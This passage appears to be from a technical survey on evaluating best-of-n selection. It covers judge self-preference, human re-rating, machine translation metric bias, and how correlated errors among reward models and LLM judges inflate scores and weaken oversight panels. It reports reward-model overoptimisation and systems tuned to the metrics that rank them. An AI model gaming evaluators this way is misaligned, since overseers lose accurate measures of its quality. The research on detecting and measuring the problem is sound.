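Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. The score was 23.6% when the judge was the same model, 8.9% when it was another model in the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging in place of GPT-4o, and 2.8% when it came from an older series by the same developer, such as GPT-3.5. More distantly related judges may share fewer preferences with the model, but the older judges were also weaker, and noisier verdicts would also lower the score.

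Judges from different developers can still have the same preferences. When the researchers paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the scores were close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7% for two sizes of trained model, which means the two judges gave each trained model about the same win rate. Both judges may have been impartial, or they may have had the same preferences, which replacing one judge with the other would not reveal.

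### Judges that wrote the candidates

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. If the judge wrote the candidates and another model wrote the baseline, self-preference raises the win rate even at n = 1. It should add a similar amount at larger n, unless the reward model also selects for features the judge favours. If the baseline is an unselected answer from the same model, most of the effect cancels because the judge wrote both answers. The studies below measure self-preference without best-of-n selection, so they give only a rough indication of how large the effect might be with it.

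Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models favoured their own summaries of news articles, and that this tendency was related to their ability to recognise their own writing. But a judge may favour its own answers because they are better, so Chen and colleagues used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

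That second figure may reflect difficulty more than self-preference, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's equally inferior one and measuring how often the judge chose it. Across 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In the repeat of the 2024 news experiment, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones.

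Some self-preference remained, especially in the larger Qwen models. Awuni and colleagues also found that judges favoured models from their own family. They compared how often judges from different families chose the same model's answers, which holds answer quality constant. Judges from the model's own family chose its answers 6.7 percentage points more often on average, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

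Judges should not see the names of the models they are comparing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had produced a response. Labelling a response as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

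An answer's origin can still influence a judge when model names are hidden. In experiments by Li and colleagues, judges could not reliably recognise answers from models trained on text the judges had generated, but they still favoured those answers. Rewriting the answers in a different style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

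### Several judges on the same candidates

A direct test of a judge's independence would use one reward model to select the winners, then compare scores from several developers' judges with human ratings or verified answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) comes close to this design. In its best-of-16 test, several judges assessed the same 1,920 candidate programs, and unit tests measured correctness.

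When judging its own programs, Qwen3-1.7B overstated correctness by 0.588 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B overstated it by 0.378 on the same candidates. There was no separate reward model, so these figures probably exceed what an independent judge would show. Having the judge write its own solution before scoring reduced the overstatement for judges that could solve the problems, but increased it for Qwen3-1.7B.

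The wording of the instructions mattered as much as the choice of judge. When a one-word change made the instructions lenient instead of strict, Llama and Mistral judges went from rejecting too many correct programs to accepting far too many incorrect ones. An evaluator should therefore use the same instructions at every n. Comparing the selected output with a baseline also gives some protection, because a lenient judge is lenient towards both answers.

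## Human re-rating of selected outputs

Reward models and language-model judges are substitutes for human raters, and both can be wrong about the answers that best-of-n returns. In human re-rating, people rate these answers after selection, so the errors that led to an answer being selected do not affect its new rating unless the raters make the same errors.

### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first fixes the prompts, n and the number of ratings. As with a language-model judge, a human rater compares each selected answer with an unselected answer from the same language model, and a tie counts as half a win. The rater reads the two answers in random order, sees no scores or model names, and does not know which answer was selected. The inflation is the win rate that the reward model's scores predict for these pairs minus the human win rate.

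The ratings have to be new because older ones may have influenced the selection. If the reward model was trained on them, best-of-n favours whatever those raters overrated. Human rating errors can also inflate a result without a reward model. If three people rate all 16 candidates and the evaluator reports the highest average as the winner's score, the optimizer's curse applies to that score too, and only a new rating of the winner avoids it.

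Some prompts are harder than others, and some raters are stricter. When the same rater judges both answers to the same prompt, these differences affect both ratings similarly and largely cancel in the comparison.

Hiding from raters which answer the reward model selected rarely blinds them completely. Selected answers are often longer or more heavily formatted than ordinary ones, so an attentive rater may learn to recognise them. Including some pairs in which neither answer was selected makes this harder to learn.

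### How many ratings

Suppose people really prefer the selected answer 55% of the time, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% at the 5% significance level. Let m be the number of comparisons, one per prompt. The calculation has three steps.

- The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√m.
- A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects 50% when the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors away from it. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true rate must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total.
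- Setting 2.80 × 0.5/√m equal to 0.05 gives √m = 28, so m = 784.

This would cost about $235 at the crowdworker price given in *AlpacaFarm*, $300 per 1,000 judgments. Expert raters cost more. The number of comparisons needed depends strongly on the size of the effect.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 65% | 87 |

A few hundred ratings can therefore show that best-of-64 beats an unselected answer, but usually not that it beats best-of-32. Ties increase the number of pairs needed. If raters declare ties on 20% of pairs and the preference among the rest is 55%, the evaluator needs 980 pairs to get 784 clear verdicts.

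Adding prompts is more efficient than asking several people to rate each pair. The labellers in the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. With that agreement rate and a win rate near 50%, two votes on the same pair have a correlation of 2 × 0.708 − 1, or about 0.42. Using three raters per pair would therefore reduce the number of prompts from 784 to 479, but increase the number of ratings to 1,437. A second rating on some of the pairs is still useful for measuring agreement. Spreading the work over many raters also helps, because one person's habits do not average out over prompts.

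Inflation is the gap between the win rate the reward model predicts and the rate at which people prefer the winner, so showing that the winner beats the baseline does not measure it. If the reward model predicts a win rate of 80% and people prefer the winner in 65% of 784 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the human rate is about 62% to 68%. The inflation is between about 12 and 18 percentage points if we treat the predicted rate as exact. Evaluators who cannot afford this many ratings can combine a smaller number with automatic scores for every prompt.

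### Best-of-128 in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have used learned metrics to choose among candidate translations for years, and they also employ people to mark translation errors. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared metric scores with human ratings of the same selected translations. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each sentence, used each of many quality metrics to select one, and scored the selected translations with all the other metrics. People then rated the translations that some of the metrics had selected.

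The study covers two kinds of selection. One is "QE decoding", which uses a learned quality-estimation (QE) metric to predict each candidate translation's quality from the source sentence and the candidate, without a reference translation. It then selects the candidate with the best predicted quality. This is best-of-n with n = 128 and the QE metric in place of the reward model.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead scores the candidates against one another. It uses each of the 128 translations in turn as the reference, measures how closely each candidate matches it, and selects the candidate with the best average score. This takes about 16,000 comparisons per sentence, whereas QE decoding takes 128 scores. MBR decoding favours candidates that resemble the others, so a mistake that many of them share can raise a candidate's score.

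The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the likeliest next word and produces a single translation. The table compares it with best-of-128 selection by one QE metric, MetricX-QE. The figures are averages over 14 language pairs.

| Scoring metric | Better when | Greedy | Selected by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE | Lower | 1.16 | 0.349 |
| MetricX | Lower | 1.58 | 0.899 |
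| XCOMET-XXL | Higher | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | Higher | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET22 | Higher | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | Higher | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| chrF | Higher | 57.2 | 49.3 |

The selecting metric's score improved by 70%, which alone is weak evidence of better translations. Scores also improved on XCOMET-XXL, which was not used for selection, and on five other learned metrics. They worsened on COMET22, BLEURT, and chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation and can penalise a good paraphrase. An evaluator with only automatic scores could have reported either a gain or a loss, depending on the metric.

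Kovacs and colleagues had human raters score translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese to English, and English to German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam. Raters used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a protocol in which an expert marks each error and its severity. The marks add up to a score from 0 to 25, where 0 means no errors. The same rater scored every translation of a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters could not favour one selection method.

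Human raters found no general improvement over greedy decoding in translations selected with MetricX-QE, and rated its English-to-Malayalam translations significantly worse. The seven other single metrics tested with human raters, some used for QE decoding and others for MBR, did not generally beat greedy decoding either. Three of them did significantly worse in one language pair each. Kovacs and colleagues conclude that evaluating with a different metric does not remove the bias, probably because the learned metrics share errors.

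Selection improved human ratings when the researchers ranked the candidates by several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. People rated these outputs significantly better than greedy output, and the method had the best human scores in every language pair except English to Hindi.

### A fluent mistranslation

Selecting with a single metric often made translations more fluent but less accurate. In Chinese-to-English user reviews, for example, selecting with MetricX-QE reduced the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.18 but raised the average penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.20.

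One Chinese passage shows how a metric can reward such a trade. A customer calls to ask whether an order has shipped. In the next sentence, translated literally, the seller says not yet and can ship in the afternoon. The table gives the key words from four of the translations Kovacs and colleagues obtained, with two automatic scores and the human penalty for each.

| Method | Key words | MetricX (lower is better) | CometKiwi23-XXL (higher is better) | Human penalty |
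|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | "said not yet" | 0.659 | 0.83 | 1 |
| MBR with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL | "don't have it in stock yet" | 0.259 | 0.70 | 11 |
| Best-of-128 with MetricX-QE | "hadn't shipped it" | 0.438 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Best-of-128 with CometKiwi23-XXL | "was not ready yet" | 0.264 | 0.87 | 0 |

The second translation is natural English, but it mentions stock, which is not in the source. It still had the best MetricX score of the four and a perfect XCOMET-XXL score of 1.000. A reader who saw only the English might also prefer it, because it explains the delay. The human rater, who had the source and the surrounding text, gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy and 1 for fluency.

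The mistake came from MBR decoding. Both best-of-128 selections for this sentence were error-free, and CometKiwi23-XXL gave the stock translation a lower score than the greedy one. The example therefore shows how a learned metric can overrate a fluent mistranslation, but it is not a case of best-of-n failing.

### How far the translation result reaches

Only one person rated each translation, which Kovacs and colleagues attribute to their budget. For the same passage, the rater deducted nothing from the last translation in the table, which says that the order "was not ready yet", but deducted 5 points for accuracy from another method's translation, which says that it "is not yet ready". Averaging over hundreds of segments evens out such inconsistencies but does not remove the effect of a rater's consistent habits.

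The samples were also fairly small. By the earlier calculation, 400 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a 57% win rate, but a lower chance of detecting a 55% one. This is only a rough guide, because error scores carry more information than simple preferences. Even so, the lack of a significant gain in one language pair does not rule out a modest gain.

Every candidate came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and other generators might give different results. The conclusion is also limited because raters did not score a random sample from the 128 candidates. If random samples are worse than greedy output, selection by MetricX-QE may have been better than random selection even though it did not beat greedy decoding.

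In earlier studies cited by Kovacs and colleagues, people did prefer translations selected by MBR or QE decoding to greedy ones (Freitag and colleagues, 2022 and 2023; Tomani and colleagues, 2023). Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection had more room to help in those studies because older translation systems produced less fluent text. Professional reference translations beat greedy output in the earlier human evaluations, whereas greedy output beat the references in all six language pairs in the evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues. If their explanation is right, a metric that rewards fluency can improve a weak generator's output without improving a strong one's, and human evaluations would have to be repeated as language models improve.

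### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for the problem of using the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. When they used MBR decoding with COMET-22 to select among 20 candidate translations from English to Chinese, the COMET-22 score rose from 87.22 to 88.38. Among ordinary systems, a difference of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high for selected output, because the conversion from score differences to human preferences assumes no selection.

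In the same study, COMET-22 and chrF agreed on the direction of change for over 70% of individual translations when a larger translation model was compared with a smaller one, both using greedy decoding. After selection with COMET-22, agreement fell to about 63%, and in about a third of cases COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. Where chrF had not changed, COMET-22 still rose by almost 2 points on average.

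Pombal and colleagues checked for the same distortion using human ratings from the 2024 evaluation by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They compared a system that used COMET to select its output with GPT-4, which did not. COMET's scores for the selected translations were again too high relative to human scores. The two systems differ in more than selection, so this evidence is weaker than new human ratings of selected and unselected output from one model would be.

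Some researchers now include human ratings from the start. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one quality estimation metric only for selection, evaluates the selected translations with five others, and adds a human evaluation for English to Japanese.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT 2025

WMT's 2025 translation task offers a larger comparison of metric scores with human ratings. In August, the organisers published an automatic ranking based on three trained metrics and two language-model judges. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that select among candidate translations, and said that human ratings would replace it.

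The machine translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every human-evaluated language pair except English to Bhojpuri, but its results with human raters were uneven (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The places below count the professional human translation as a competitor, except for Italian. A range of places means that the ratings do not clearly separate the systems. Scores run from 0 to 100.

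| English to | Automatic place | Human place | Human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT is a strong system, but the metrics overrated it. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning to score well on XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge. The automatic ranking used similar metrics, a smaller XCOMET model and the same type of judge built on other language models. The organisers suggest that this similarity may have inflated the system's scores. They saw the same pattern in other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to select among candidates.

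These results come from competing systems rather than a controlled test of best-of-n, and the collapse in Egyptian Arabic probably has another cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and QE metrics would probably miss this mistake because they usually aren't given the target language.

WMT could not afford to have people rate every entry, so the organisers chose which systems to rate by their automatic ranking. They took the eight highest-ranked systems in the category for small, openly available models, then added the highest-ranked of the rest until they had 18. A system that scores too high on the automatic metrics can therefore take a better system's place, and the human ratings cannot reveal the mistake because nobody rates the excluded system. The same problem would arise in evaluating best-of-n if raters saw only the prompts with a large gain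 in reward-model score.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a newer selection method that compares candidates with one another in a round-robin vote. Its choices correlate much better with human judgements than those of more standard methods. The higher correlation suggests better selection, but it does not measure how much the winners' scores overstate their quality.

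### Raters who share the reward model's errors

Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisation models to different degrees against a reward model, then asked people to judge the summaries. As optimisation increased, people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, while the reward model predicted further improvement.

In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers thought highly of the summaries a model had learned to write from their feedback, but the researchers considered them fairly poor. More ratings from those labellers would only have confirmed the high scores. Stiennon and colleagues therefore worked more closely with their labellers and compared the labellers' judgements with their own. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

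In the usual example of the normal model, with s = σ = 1 and n = 16, the winner's score averages 2.50 and its true quality averages 1.25. Suppose the reward model's own labellers re-rate the winners, and a quarter of the reward model's error variance comes from a habit that all of them share, such as overrating confident answers. Their new ratings would average 1.56, so the evaluator would measure an inflation of 0.94 instead of 1.25. More raters from the same group would narrow the error bars around 1.56 but would not move the estimate towards 1.25.

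The habit is not an error if the answers are meant for people like the labellers. If the answers are meant for doctors or programmers, the evaluator should recruit raters from those groups who did not contribute to the training data.

New raters can still repeat the reward model's errors if both relied on the same guidelines. When guidelines reward completeness without mentioning accuracy, any group of raters will tend to favour long answers, as will a reward model trained under them. High agreement among raters does not rule this out. In the WMT 2025 evaluation, correlations between annotators ranged from 0.17 (English to Maasai) to 0.96 (English to Egyptian Arabic). The three Egyptian Arabic annotators gave almost no credit to many translations, and their high correlation does not show whether they were right.

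Vague instructions can also make ratings inconsistent. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and one WMT task asked for Cyrillic. Kocmi and colleagues found that annotators marked every word of some Latin-script translations as an error but scored those translations anywhere from 10 to 90. The annotators also left some non-existent words unmarked. When a researcher re-annotated 40 documents, the original scores of two systems appeared too high, and the annotators may have penalised two others too heavily for their script.

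### Persuasive errors

Raters cannot penalise an error they do not notice, and selection can make errors harder to notice. A reward model trained on human choices learns to give high scores to some wrong answers that people accept, such as those with a confident explanation or a plausible citation, so best-of-n tends to select them.

Suppose selected and baseline answers are both correct 60% of the time, and raters recognise every correct answer. Raters notice 70% of the errors in the baseline answers but only 40% of the errors in the selected answers, because those errors are better disguised.

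| | Baseline | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong but accepted by raters | 12% | 24% |
| Judged correct | 72% | 84% |

The ratings rose by 12 percentage points, although accuracy did not change. Using many new raters who are blind to the method will not change this result.

Giving raters better information helps more than adding raters. The rater who caught the stock mistranslation could read the Chinese source and the sentence before it. For other tasks, raters could use the documents an answer relies on, a calculator, a way to run code or enough time to look up the answer's claims. Raters should also judge accuracy separately from style, because better writing can hide a loss of accuracy when they give only an overall preference.

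To measure how often raters miss errors, an evaluator can include answers that specialists have already checked. These should be best-of-n winners, because errors in ordinary answers may be much easier to spot. In the example above, a test using ordinary answers would give a detection rate of 70%, although raters catch only 40% of the errors in selected answers.

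## Evaluators that share the selecting model's errors

Held-out reward models, language-model judges and human raters can all repeat some of the selecting model's mistakes. In the normal model, how much of the original inflation returns depends on the covariance between the selecting model's errors and the second evaluator's errors on answers to the same prompt.

### A second evaluator's score for the winner

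The selecting model scores an answer r = q + e, as before, and a second evaluator scores it r′ = q + e′. Both errors, e and e′, are normally distributed and independent of the quality q.

- The winner's selecting score averages κ_n√(s² + σ²).
- Among answers with a selecting score of r, the second evaluator's error averages r × Cov(e, e′)/(s² + σ²). This is the usual regression of one normal quantity on another.
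- On the winner, the second evaluator's error therefore averages κ_n Cov(e, e′)/√(s² + σ²). Its score is too high by this amount.

If both errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, their covariance is ρσ², and the excess is ρ times the original inflation. The table uses s = σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

| n | Selecting score | Second evaluator's score | True quality | Second evaluator's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
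| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 2.49 | 1.66 | 0.83 |

The excess over true quality grows with n, but here the second evaluator's score is always 1.5 times the true quality. Someone who measures inflation only by the gap between the two scores finds half of it at every n.

Using more prompts narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce the excess. At n = 16, the second evaluator's scores for the winners have a standard deviation of about 1.1 across prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.66 to 2.09 with 100 prompts and from 1.85 to 1.89 with 10,000. Both intervals exclude the true value of 1.25.

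When the two evaluators' errors have different variances, the second evaluator overstates the winner's quality by ρσ′/σ times the selecting model's inflation, where ρ is the correlation between the errors and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the selecting model's and second evaluator's errors. With σ′ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the second evaluator gives the winner an average score of 3.12, which is higher than the selecting model's own inflated score. If the correlation is negative, the second evaluator's score is too low.

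The gap between the two models' scores is not enough to determine ρ, the correlation between their errors. With equal error variances, the gain measured by the second evaluator is smaller than the selecting model's apparent gain by a fraction (1 − reliability) × (1 − ρ). The 24% shortfall that Eisenstein and colleagues measured across pretraining seeds would fit a reliability of 0.76 with no shared error or a reliability of 0.50 with ρ = 0.52 equally well.

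### Why panels help only in part

Using several judges seems an obvious way to cancel their mistakes. Suppose J judges have errors of variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. Their average score then has an error variance of

v = σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J] = σ²/J_eff, where J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

J_eff is the effective panel size, the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. With ρ = 0.5, four judges give J_eff = 1.6, and J_eff stays below 1/ρ = 2 however many judges are added.

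If the winner is the output with the panel's highest average score, the earlier formulas apply with v in place of σ². The table again uses s = σ = 1 and n = 16.

| Selecting panel | Effective size | True quality of winner | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Four judges, ρ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Sixteen judges, ρ = 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.43 | 0.76 |
| Four independent judges | 4.0 | 1.58 | 0.39 |

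A panel of judges helps less when it only evaluates the winner. Its error on the winner is the average of its judges' errors. If each judge's errors correlate at 0.5 with the selecting model's, the average score is 1.87 whether the panel has one judge or fifty.

Using some judges to select and another to evaluate does not eliminate the inflation either. Suppose the average score of four judges selects the answer, and a fifth judge, whose errors correlate at 0.5 with each of theirs, evaluates it. The fifth judge's excess is 0.69, slightly more than the 0.62 with a single selecting judge. Averaging reduces the selecting judges' individual errors, so the error they share with the fifth has more influence on which answer wins.

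### A bound on the overstatement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a limit on how far a panel can overstate the quality of the answer it selects. They separate the amount by which the panel overrates every answer to a prompt, b, from the error that varies between answers. The average overstatement is at most

b + √(2v log n).

The proof assumes that the panel's error e_i on each candidate is sub-Gaussian, which is a weaker condition than normality. Roughly, this means that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the average of exp(λe_i) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ.

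- Apart from b, the overstatement is the winner's error, which cannot exceed the largest error among the n candidates.
- For any positive λ, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λe_i) over all candidates. That sum averages at most n exp(λ²v/2).
- Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log n)/λ + λv/2.
- This expression is smallest at λ = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n).

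The bound does not require the candidates to be independent. It also covers a search that uses earlier scores to generate new candidates, provided that the errors still meet the condition given the search's full history. This is hard to satisfy, because a search that has found a judge's weakness will keep producing answers that exploit it.

The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the winner is always the candidate with the largest error. For four judges with ρ = 0.5 and n = 16, it gives 1.86, while the normal model gives 0.87. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and n, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The bound is more useful for showing the limit of adding judges, which lowers the bound only by reducing v. A shared error keeps v from falling below ρσ².

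### What the judges' scores cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab prove that an evaluator cannot estimate the shared error from the scores without further assumptions.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Quality, case 1 | Quality, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

In case 1 the panel's average is exactly right. In case 2 the answers are equally good, but the panel overrates A by one point and underrates B by one. Both cases produce the same scores. The general proof uses the fact that, for any set of judges, adding some amount to each answer's quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error on that answer leaves every score unchanged. If the amounts average zero over the answers, the judges' errors still average zero, so even a panel known to be unbiased on average could be in either case.

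Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their error that they do not share, so it does not help detect the shared part. If the errors of J judges have equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, and the judges do not differ in general strictness, the average squared distance between their scores and the panel's mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. The table shows four judges with σ = 1.

| ρ | Disagreement | Error variance of the panel's average |
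|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The two columns always add up to σ², apart from rounding, so when judges are equally accurate, a panel that agrees more has a less reliable average. An evaluator who discards the prompts on which judges disagree may therefore keep the ones on which they all make the same error.

### Two outside measures of quality

Estimating a shared error requires information from outside the panel, such as human ratings or an automatic check of the answer. If the only outside measure is imperfect, its error looks like an error the judges share. Suppose the measure is m₁ = q + η₁, where η₁ is its error, with variance τ². Subtracting m₁ from a judge's score gives e − η₁ instead of e. The same η₁ enters every judge's estimated error, which adds τ² to all their variances and covariances.

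Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to add a second measure, m₂ = q + η₂, whose error is unrelated to the first measure's error and to the judges' errors. The evaluator subtracts each measure from the panel's average score and computes the covariance of the two differences across unselected answers to the same prompt. The differences are e − η₁ and e − η₂, where e is now the panel's average error. Since e is all they have in common, their covariance is the variance of e.

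In a simulation with four judges and ρ = 0.5, the true variance was 0.625. As the measures' error variance rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from one measure rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two measures stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

The method also gives Cov(e, e′), the quantity in the formula for a second evaluator. It is the covariance between the selecting model's score minus m₁ and the second evaluator's score minus m₂.

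The method depends on the measures' errors being unrelated. If both measures and all the judges overrate confident answers equally, that error cancels in both differences, so the estimate doesn't include it. If only the two measures share an error, the estimate is too high. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the measures work differently, as an exact answer check and a held-out judge do.

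Two learned judges, reward models built on Llama and Mistral, were poor outside measures. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On those prompts, the estimated loss from imperfect selection was 4.0 using one model's scores and 7.3 using the other's.

### How the theory fared on real judges

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to four reward models on answers from two small language models. They used a held-out reward model from another family as a proxy for true quality. They compared selection from 32 candidates by a single reward model with selection by a panel of four from three families.

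| Language model | Effective size of four judges | Overstatement, one judge | Overstatement, four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.56 | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.49 | 1.27 | 0.69 |

An effective size near 1.5 implies an average error correlation of a little over 0.5. The researchers estimated the effective size against a single imperfect measure, a weakness the two-measure method is meant to fix. Noise in that measure lowers the estimate, while errors the measure shares with the panel raise it. The comparison tested only one panel of four judges, so part of the improvement may be due to the particular judges chosen.

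A second experiment avoided both problems. The researchers formed all 31 possible panels from five judges and applied each to the same GSM8K answers, which they could check exactly. Compared with the average single judge, the panel of five reduced the overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). It also chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

Even with these gains, the plain average of the five judges chose a correct answer from 32 candidates on only 10% of the test prompts, although about 37% had a correct candidate. None of the five other ways of combining or choosing judges clearly selected better answers than the plain average. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

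The researchers also tried to turn the two-measure method into a guarantee for real data by replacing the estimated error variance with an upper limit, which is the estimate plus a margin for sampling error. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate was 0.017 but the margin was about 0.61, so the guarantee allowed the largest error possible on the scale in every case they examined. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Reducing it to 0.017, a factor of 36, would take about 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000, and an evaluator who could check that many answers would have little need for the guarantee.

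### How strongly models' errors correlate

The usefulness of a second evaluator depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement only on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

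Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither. A model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They calculate how often two models would choose the same option, subtract the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divide by the largest possible excess. A score of zero means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains, and a score of one means they agree completely. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

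Similarity between models also affected grading. When Qwen2.5-72B graded free-text answers without an answer key, it marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Kohli (2026) measured error correlations between judges directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

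*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. In each pair, one answer is known to be better.

| Judges | Source | Task | Error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine, from seven families | Kohli | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
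| The same nine | Kohli | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | Hossain and colleagues | RewardBench | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Choosing judges from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors, at 0.60, while pairs from the same company averaged 0.44. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

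Mixing strong and weak judges appears to help more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a frontier judge and those of an open-weight one. The correlation is low partly because the judges' error rates differ. The frontier judges were wrong on about 11% of pairs and the open-weight ones on about 34%. With those error rates, the correlation cannot exceed 0.49, even if the stronger judge errs only where the weaker one does.

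These correlations are only a rough guide to best-of-n. Most come from right-or-wrong verdicts on many different questions, but the formula for a second evaluator needs the correlation between score errors on answers to the same prompt. Comparisons of two answers to one prompt, as in RewardBench, are closer to what the formula needs. If score errors also correlated at 0.56, a second frontier judge's scores would still show 56% of the inflation, or 0.70 in the usual example at n = 16. The correlation could also be higher among winners than among ordinary answers, which may be why several metrics overrated the winners in the translation experiment.

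### Separate data, same mistake

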